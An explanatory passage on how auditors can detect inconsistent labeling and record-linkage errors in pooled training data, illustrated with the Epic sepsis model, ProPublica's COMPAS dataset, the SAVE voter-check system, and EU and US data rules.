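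An auditor of hospital data could adapt this test by giving each patient the image of another patient from the same hospital. In the example with rates of 40% and 10%, a model that recognized only the hospital would keep its AUROC of 0.70. The AUROC of a model that recognized the disease perfectly would fall from 1 to about 0.56. It would stay above 0.5 because the disease is more common at the first hospital.

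The Schulers' third check is to score the model separately within each source and, where possible, within finer groups such as a single strain. A large drop should cause concern. For example, the AUROC for mutants fell from 0.927 to 0.729 among studies that had both mutants and controls. For gene labels, accuracy within a study and strain ranged from 0.50 to 0.85, while always choosing the most common label in each group would score between 0.48 and 0.54. The network had therefore learned something beyond the source, but the extra signal could still come from scanning differences within a study. The estimates are also rough, because some of these groups contain only 10 to 24 mice.

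An auditor can also measure how much probability the model gives to labels that occur in a case's own source, and how many of its errors name labels from other sources. The mouse network gave labels from the same study 98.8% of its probability on average, and only 2 of its 20 errors named a gene from a different study. We would expect this from a model that recognizes studies, but a model that recognized mutations would also stay within the right study. Withholding the least confident predictions removed those two errors but kept nearly all the others.

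Next, the auditor compares the errors with the labels available in each source. The Schulers did this and traced 18 of the 20 gene errors to a shared study and strain, although only 8 of the 120 possible pairs of gene labels share both.

The last check is whether a pattern of errors appears in both the validation and test data. In the test data, the network tended to mistake the gene *Spry4* for its relatives, but in the validation data it did this with *Spry2*. Most labels had fewer than ten test mice, so chance could easily produce such patterns. Even a pattern that appears in both sets could come from the sources, because both sets contain data from the same studies.

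The checks on own-source probability and error patterns add little for a typical hospital pool. If every hospital has patients with and without pneumonia, both labels occur at every source, so the model always assigns 100% probability to a source's own labels. An auditor would rely mainly on the label counts, the metadata baseline and the within-source scores.

The Schulers tested the checks on one collection in which labels followed sources unusually closely, so we don't know how well they detect weaker overlap. They also advise matching the test to the claim. A random split is enough to show that a model works on new cases from the same sources. Showing that it detects the condition requires comparisons within sources, and showing that it works elsewhere requires holding out whole sources. Holding out a source is impossible when it is the only one that supplies a label, because no examples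 of that label would be left for training.

### Testing each source's model on the other source

The Schulers' checks can't distinguish a hospital with more disease from one with a looser definition of it. Ianatchkova's framework tries to do this with three pieces of evidence about two sources. The auditor trains a classifier to tell their inputs apart, compares their label rates, and tests a model trained on each source at both. Yang and colleagues also tested models across datasets to find conflicting labels, but Ianatchkova looks mainly at the direction of the errors:

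net direction = share of cases the model labels too high − share it labels too low,

with "too high" and "too low" judged by the labels of the source where the auditor tests it.

In the two-hospital example, 20% of patients fall between the two cut-offs. A's model labels these patients positive when tested at B, but B recorded them as negative, so the model's net direction is +0.20. B's model makes the opposite error at A and gets −0.20. If the hospitals used the same cut-off and B had sicker patients, a perfect model from either hospital would have a net direction of zero at both.

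| What differs between the sources | Can a classifier tell them apart? | Label rates | Errors across sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling convention | No | Usually differ | Lean in opposite directions |
| How common the condition is | Sometimes | Differ | Small, or no clear direction |
| Scanners, in a way that software can correct | Yes, until corrected | Similar | Small, or no clear direction |
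| Scanners, in a way that changes how the disease looks | Yes | Similar | Can look like a difference in convention |

Ianatchkova first tested this on artificial data, with 5,000 cases per source and a severity score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the sources differed only in their cut-offs, the classifier could not tell them apart and the errors leaned in opposite directions. The net direction ranged from about −0.35 to 0.50 across the cut-offs tested, but stayed close to zero when the patients' average severity was changed by similar amounts instead. When both changed, the pattern remained if the cut-offs were far enough apart, but a difference in patients could hide a small difference in cut-offs or be mistaken for one.

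The thesis seems to describe one of these results backwards. Source B had the lower cut-off, so A's model should have labeled too few of B's cases positive, but the thesis reports that it labeled too many. The X-ray results are in the expected direction.

Ianatchkova used 6,724 hip X-rays with Kellgren–Lawrence grades. In source A, grades 2 and above counted as positive. She created source B from the same collection by changing one or two things at a time.

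| Change at source B | Net direction, A's model at B | Net direction, B's model at A |
|---|---|---|
| Positive from grade 1 instead of grade 2 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| 80% of grade 0 images removed | Small | Small and similar |
| Both changes | −0.24 | 0.09 |
| Blurred images with less contrast | Positive | Positive |

A's model had a net direction of 0.12 even on A's own images, because it flagged too many patients. The other figures are therefore better compared with a model's result at its own source than with zero. The classifier was right 51% of the time, about chance, when only the cut-off differed, and 100% of the time for the blurred images.

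The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fall in net direction from 0.12 to −0.02 in the first test was built into the design. With a yes/no label, the net direction equals the share of patients the model flags minus the share the source labels positive. A's model saw the same images in this test as at A, so it made the same predictions. Lowering the cut-off therefore had to reduce its net direction by the share of images with grade 1, which was about 13% according to the thesis's label rates. The test with grade 0 images removed is stronger evidence, because the model itself had to flag a larger share of patients as disease became more common.

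The framework detects a labeling difference only when one source's rule is stricter or looser than the other's. If B's labelers marked as positive 10% of patients whom A's would mark negative, and marked as negative another 10% whom A's would mark positive, the net direction would be zero even though they disagreed on 20% of patients. A classifier may also fail to tell the sources apart because it is too weak.

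The clearest pattern, in which inputs from different hospitals are indistinguishable, is rare in real data. Zech and colleagues' network identified the hospital for over 99.9% of chest X-rays, so an auditor of those data would also have to consider scanner differences. Ianatchkova suggests correcting the images until the classifier can no longer separate the sources, confirming that models still recognize the disease, and repeating the tests. In the artificial data, she could do this by deleting the one misleading input. Nobody knows in advance which features of an X-ray to delete, and she did not try to correct the blurred images.

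### Having every source label the same cases

The most direct evidence of inconsistent labeling comes from having each source label the same cases under its own rule. The patients' true states may still be unknown, but every source is labeling the same patients and scans. Any difference in positive rates must therefore come from the rules, the labelers or chance, rather than from sicker patients or different scanners.

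Several details of the design matter:

- Each source's staff should see what they normally see. If they usually have the patient's history, a bare image will not show how they label in practice.
- They should not see the existing labels, which could influence them.
- Several people from each source should take part, or one strict radiologist could pass for a strict hospital.
- The sample should include cases from every source, because labelers may judge images from an unfamiliar scanner differently.

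A Dutch study did something close to this with the knee grading scale. *Impact of different descriptions of the Kellgren and Lawrence classification criteria* (Schiphof, de Klerk and colleagues, 2011) used X-rays from 3,071 people in Rotterdam. Two readers graded about 90% of them with the original wording and a random fifth with each of four other versions. Schiphof's thesis, *Identifying Knee Osteoarthritis*, includes the study and reports the share of knees that were positive when grade 1 counted as positive. It was about 18% under the original wording, about 24% under three of the other versions, and almost 50% under the fourth. For grade 1, the fourth version kept the original's "possible osteophytic lipping" but left out its doubtful narrowing of the joint space.

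The differences were smaller at grade 2, which most studies use, but not always negligible. Under a version that required only definite osteophytes, 10.5% of knees were positive, compared with 5.5% under the original wording. The same two readers used every version, so the study isolates the effect of the wording. Readers at two hospitals would also differ in training and habits.

The study also shows why an auditor needs to know how often labelers disagree under a single rule. With the original wording and a grade 1 cut-off, the two readers disagreed on 24% of the knees they both graded, so two hospitals could disagree that often without having different rules. However, careless errors should go in both directions about equally, while a stricter rule produces more disagreements in one direction. McNemar's test compares the two directions.

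To plan such a test, an auditor needs the difference to detect, d, and the share of cases on which the two sources will disagree, p_d. The *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula that Connor published in 1987:

n = [1.96 √p_d + 0.84 √(p_d − d²)]² / d².

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a 10-point difference in the positive rate, d is 0.10, and the number of cases depends on how much the sources disagree.

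| Positive only at the first source | Positive only at the second | Total disagreement | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 77 |
| 15% | 5% | 20% | 155 |
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 234 |

About 150 to 250 cases should therefore be enough for two sources, unless their labelers are very inconsistent. *Some Practical Considerations and a Crude Formula for Estimating Sample Size* offers a simpler rule:

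n = 16pq(1 − r)/d²,

where p is the average positive rate, q is 1 − p and r is the correlation between the two sets of labels. If the sources label 30% and 20% of cases positive and disagree on 20%, r is about 0.49 and the rule gives 153 cases, almost the same as the longer formula.

If the auditor gave each hospital different patients, detecting the same gap between 30% and 20% would take about 290 patients per hospital, and the auditor still couldn't tell whether the patients or the labeling rules caused it.

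An audit needs more cases when the condition is rare or the pool is larger. If the positive rates are 5% and 3% and the sources disagree on 3% of cases, detecting the 2-point difference takes nearly 600 cases. An auditor can save labor by including extra borderline cases, but must then weight the results to estimate the difference among ordinary patients. With eight hospitals there are 28 pairs to compare, so one or two would probably look different by chance. A stricter standard for each pair raises the number of cases needed from 155 to about 310, and every hospital has to label all of them.

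A result of "no difference" is also uncertain, since a test on a sample this size misses a real 10-point gap one time in five. The auditor should report both the test result and the range of differences that fit the data.

### Checking the links

If the pooled data contains linked records, the auditor also has to find out which people the linkage missed or confused with someone else. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* demonstrates three methods on English hospital records linking mothers to their babies.

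The most informative method compares the links with a sample of known matches. Fifteen hospitals had recorded the health service numbers of mother and baby together, which gave the researchers reliable matches for 72,817 babies. The researchers' linkage software, which did not use those numbers, linked 99.6% of the babies, and 0.9% of its links were to the wrong mother.

Without such data, people have to review a random sample of links by hand. If they check 300 links and find no false ones, the true rate of false links could still be about 1%. To find missed matches, they also need to review pairs that the software rejected, especially those just below the threshold. The routine review of pairs between two thresholds, which *Administrative Data Linkage in Brazil* also describes, can't replace these checks because it doesn't measure errors outside that range.

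Reviewing records by hand can be impractical. For a French registry of kidney patients, *Linking disease registries and nationwide healthcare administrative databases* notes that reviewers would have had to go through patients' medical records and obtain further legal authorizations. Samples with known matches may also be unusually clean. In the English example, a smaller share of babies went unlinked in the reference sample than nationally.

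Comparing linked and unlinked people requires less work. In the English data, 68.0% of correctly linked babies were White, compared with 55.6% of the babies the software failed to link. Birth weight was missing for 12.2% of the first group and 78.5% of the second, which suggests that incomplete records caused many of the failures. A high overall link rate can hide such differences. In this case, the failures affected only 0.4% of babies.

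This comparison works only if everyone should have a match because, as Harron and colleagues point out, a match rate helps only if you know how many records should link. Every baby has a mother, but most hospital patients have no death record. For deaths, an auditor can compare each group's linked death rate with published rates for people of the same age. The auditor can also estimate false matches by running the software on people who can't have a true one, such as patients known to be alive. Even without names, an auditor can spot some false links, such as a hospital admission after the patient's death or one death record attached to two people.

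The third method is to repeat the analysis at several thresholds. The guide did this for the relationship between ethnic group and delivery complications, such as birth trauma. An odds ratio of 1 means Black and White mothers had the same odds of a recorded complication.

| Links | Babies linked | False links | Odds ratio, Black compared with White mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known true matches | 100% | 0% | 0.98 |
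| Low threshold | 99.6% | 0.9% | 0.97 |
| High threshold | 89.3% | 0.3% | 0.89 |
| Exact agreement on six fields | 48.5% | 0.1% | 0.80 |

The strictest rule made the fewest false links but gave the most misleading result, because it left out more Black mothers with complications than other mothers. A model trained on those links would learn that Black mothers had about 20% lower odds of a complication, when the true matches show almost no difference.

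An auditor can retrain the model at each match-score threshold and compare its predictions for one fixed set of patients. Predictions that shift for a particular group as the threshold changes are concerning. Stable predictions are less conclusive, because false and missed matches can cancel out. Researchers can run this test without seeing any names if the linkage team gives them the match scores.

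### What requires evidence from outside the data

All these methods work by finding differences between sources, so they miss errors that every source makes. Suppose every hospital in a pool records only half of its sepsis cases because doctors everywhere overlook the same kind of patient. The label rates would match, models would transfer well between hospitals, and staff from different hospitals would agree on the shared sample, but the pooled data would label half of the septic patients as healthy. An auditor could discover this only from independent evidence, such as later test results or a review of what happened to patients labeled healthy.

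An audit is also limited by what the sources recorded. If a hospital changed scanners halfway through data collection and kept no record of it, the auditor can't separate the scanner's effect from that of a labeling change made at the same time. And an audit covers only past labels, so if a hospital later changes its labeling rule, its data will need a new audit.

Finding a difference also doesn't show which source is right. Schiphof and colleagues used patients' complaints of pain or stiffness as an outside standard for comparing versions of the knee scale. The original wording and one alternative matched the complaints best. But about 30% of the participants had knee complaints and only about 5% had definite osteoarthritis on an X-ray, so complaints are an imperfect test of what an X-ray grade should measure. The researchers concluded that the best version depends on its purpose.

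## What has this meant in medicine, courts and public agencies, and what do the rules require?

Hundreds of US hospitals were using a sepsis model before outside researchers had properly tested it. When they did, much of the argument was about how the developer had labeled sepsis.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the health record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a sepsis model, a logistic regression that turns a patient's record into a risk score. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, so its training data were pooled.

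According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic labeled every case that a hospital had billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. If the three health systems' billing habits differed as much as those in Rhee and colleagues' comparison, one system could have labeled the same illness as sepsis several times as often as another.

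In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospitalizations. They used a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's information sheet.

The timing of the label matters here as well as its content. Suppose a patient's organs begin to fail at 6 a.m., the model's score rises at 10, and a doctor orders antibiotics at noon. The model's warning came two hours early if onset is defined as the doctor's order, but four hours late if onset is defined as the organ failure, in which case it doesn't count as an early warning.

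At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of hospitalized patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis.

Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to miss few cases, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital does before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the choice of threshold can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

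Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what it meant that the model had flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. Epic counted them as people doctors might otherwise have missed, while the researchers pointed out that they were only 7% of the septic patients. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths.

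Singh said that the two teams defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that billing codes were too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. He did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. Later tests of the same model, most of them listed by Dutta and colleagues, allow a rough comparison of results under different labels.

| Sepsis label | Setting | AUROC of version 1 |
|---|---|---|
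| Billing codes, onset at clinician's action | Epic's own figures | 0.76–0.83 |
| Diagnosis codes | Cull and colleagues, 2023 | 0.83 |
| Sepsis-3 | One emergency department | 0.77 |
| Sepsis-3 | Four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Based on the CMS measure | Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 |
| Combined CDC and CMS criteria | Kamran and colleagues, 2024 | 0.62 |
| The same, using only scores from before treatment | Kamran and colleagues, 2024 | 0.47 |

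The model scored well where the test labels, like its training labels, came from codes. Labels probably don't explain the whole fall at Michigan, though. In the row for four health systems, the researchers used one written definition throughout, and the AUROC still varied by 0.19 between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar spread across nine hospitals, where the model did worse at those with more sepsis and more cancer patients. Dutta and colleagues' comparison of three sepsis definitions, which used the second version of Epic's model, is better evidence of the label's effect because the patients and the model stayed the same.

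The last row of the table shows a different problem. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected infection. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), it could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

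### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of logistic regression, it learns from Sepsis-3 labels instead of labels from billing records, and each health system can train it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

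Since the label, the type of model and the local training all changed at once, this study can't show how much of the improvement came from the label. All four health systems had adapted the model before using it, so the results don't show how it would perform without local training.

The same score still means different things in different places. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many septic patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

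Like other clinical criteria for sepsis, the new label depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics. The model's alerts may therefore affect the labels by prompting doctors to order them. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which is reassuring. But all four sites had already been using alerts from the old version, so the comparison can't show whether alerts in general had raised the rates.

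The analysis also excluded patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count, since Epic advises ignoring scores from that hour until the count is back. These patients made up 9.8% of septic encounters at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan, which had the lowest AUROC of the four sites.

In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organizations still used the original version, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one.

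### The Broward County file

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica tested COMPAS, a score that courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company Northpointe calculates it largely from a questionnaire. ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The scores did not show who had reoffended, so its reporters created that label by joining the scores to other institutions' records.

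ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the COMPAS scores by first name, last name and date of birth, as researchers at Florida State University had done in an earlier study. The reporters added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state. They counted people as recidivists if they were arrested again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court hearing.

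Some names and birth dates were wrong, so some scores were matched to the wrong criminal records. The reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases and found an error rate of 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, errors would affect about 270 of the 7,214 people in the file used for their best-known results, and plausibly from 140 to 400.

Linking errors at a rate of 3.75% probably did little harm if they were random. In ProPublica's file, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If 3.75% of the links had attached a random other person's outcome, the measured 12-point gap would be about half a point too small. Errors that fell mostly on one group, as missed matches often do, would matter more, but we can't tell from ProPublica's single overall rate whether that happened.

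ProPublica made a larger mistake in choosing whom to include. It had collected criminal records up to April 1, 2016, so it could follow people for a full two years only if Broward County had scored them by April 1, 2014. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) showed that ProPublica applied that limit to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had. Suppose the county scored two men in June 2014, and police rearrested only one of them, that September. ProPublica's data would include the rearrested man and leave out the other.

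| Date of COMPAS score | No new arrest | New arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Up to April 1, 2014 | 3,743 | 2,473 |
| After April 1, 2014 | 0 | 998 |

Counting labels by date would have revealed the problem, because everyone in the second row has the same label. When Barenstein removed these 998 people, the two-year recidivism rate fell from 45.1% to 36.2%.

The error affected some statistics in the COMPAS debate much more than others. ProPublica had emphasized that COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. This false positive rate is unchanged because it uses only people who did not reoffend, and the error removed none of them. Among defendants who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 48% of white and 28% of Black defendants as low risk, and Barenstein found that the error had little effect on these rates either.

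Northpointe based its defense on a different measure, the share of high-scoring defendants who reoffended, which was similar across groups. This share depends on how many recidivists are in the data. It was 61% for all defendants in ProPublica's figures, but it would be about 52% if the surplus recidivists were removed and COMPAS still flagged the same share of recidivists.

Both sides' figures were correct, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), because the two measures generally can't both be equal when the groups reoffend at different rates. The relationship is

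false positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m),

where r is the group's recidivism rate, v is the share of its flagged members who reoffend, and m is the share of its recidivists whom the score misses. In ProPublica's file, r/(1 − r) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if v and m had been identical for both groups, the false positive rate would therefore have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

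The dispute depends on r, and r depends on the labels in the file, which record arrests, not crimes. If police arrest people more readily in some neighborhoods, r rises there even when behavior is the same. This is annotation shift between groups of people rather than between hospitals, and correcting the dates doesn't fix it.

Northpointe did not train COMPAS on ProPublica's file, so the file's errors do not show that COMPAS learned from bad data. They did affect the tests of COMPAS and the many models that researchers later built from the file. Barenstein called it perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness, and found that researchers had generally used it as it was. One team had rebuilt its data from ProPublica's original database and may have avoided the mistake, but did not point it out. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) warns about clerical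 errors and mismatches in the file, and about using it as a general-purpose benchmark.

### Joined federal records and citizenship checks

Government agencies also join records to make decisions without training a model. A recent US example is SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which the immigration service built to check whether people qualify for government benefits. Before 2025 it could look up only immigrants and naturalized citizens. The Trump administration then connected it to Social Security data so that states could check whole voter rolls, including voters who are citizens by birth (ABC News, *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls*, 2026).

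The Social Security Administration collected its citizenship data for its own purposes, and those data can be out of date. If a woman got her Social Security number as a permanent resident and nobody updated her record after she became a citizen, a search will find the right person but return the wrong status. Better name matching wouldn't fix this. In a fact sheet it has since taken down, the administration acknowledged that SAVE might fail to confirm the citizenship of people whom Social Security records don't list as citizens, and told states to take further steps before removing anyone.

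In December 2026 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published a study of SAVE, the DHS database. *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026) calls it the first systematic study of the system. That article appeared in Democracy Docket, a partisan site that covers voting rights, but a summary of *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) gives the same main figure. SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked as possible noncitizens, and 22% of those flagged were citizens. For every million voters checked, that is 180 flags, about 40 of them wrong. The think tank believes the true number of errors is likely higher, but still judged SAVE useful for confirming that someone is a citizen, though not for proving that someone isn't.

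More than a fifth of the people the system flags are flagged wrongly, even though it is wrong about very few of the people it checks. The error rate among flagged people matters to an election official working from a list of their names.

The legal position was unsettled in 2026. The League of Women Voters sued over the government's consolidation of personal data from several databases. That summer, a federal court in Washington blocked the expanded system, finding that it violated the Privacy Act and other laws and that some states had been removing citizens from their voter rolls based on inaccurate information. Weeks later, a federal judge in Florida ordered the government to keep providing access to four states. In September, an appeals court refused to revive the system while the Washington case continued (Martinez, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS's Overhauled Voter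 Database*; Electronic Privacy Information Center, *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database*).

SAVE looks people up and reports a status, and none of these accounts describes a model trained on the joined records, so these errors are not evidence about machine learning. If an agency used the flags as training labels for "noncitizen", about a fifth of the people labeled noncitizens would actually be citizens.

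### What the rules require

The Michigan researchers partly blamed "loose federal regulations" for the rapid spread of the first sepsis model. Rules on training data now exist or are coming in Europe and the United States. None of the three rules below expressly requires an institution to disclose that its sources used different labeling conventions, though each would make such a difference harder to omit.

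Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem. It covers high-risk systems, which include some tools for predicting reoffending and many AI medical devices. Developers must manage how they source and prepare their data, including annotation, labeling, cleaning and aggregation. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, look for biases, and identify gaps. The data must be as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose.

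A developer who had pooled billing labels from one hospital with Sepsis-3 labels from another could hardly describe the labeling honestly without saying so. But the duty to describe it falls on the developer, not on the hospitals that supplied the records. The detailed description goes into technical documentation for regulators, while hospitals that use the system get instructions that must cover the training data only where appropriate.

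As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2, 2026 to listed uses such as law enforcement, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Developers should check the current amended text for the dates that apply.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers explain how they established the reference standard (the label they treat as correct) and how uncertain it is. If clinicians supplied the labels, the manufacturer should describe their grading protocol and how much their labels varied. This would reveal many differences between sites. But FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, and this guidance applies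 only to software that the agency regulates as a device. The explanation goes to the FDA, so a hospital buying the device might never see it.

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation on sharing health records, creates a quality label for datasets that researchers and companies can apply to reuse. Institutions that hold the data must provide the label for datasets collected with public funding and may provide it for others. The label covers documentation, including the data dictionary and the standards used, as well as completeness, accuracy, and any merging or linking with other datasets. Most of the rules on reuse apply from March 2029.

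A developer would learn from a good data dictionary that "sepsis" means a billing code at one hospital and a set of clinical criteria at another. How much detail the dictionaries contain will depend on the technical specifications. Each label also describes only one dataset, so a hospital can document its own convention fully without knowing that other hospitals' conventions differ, and the developer who pools the datasets would still have to compare the conventions.
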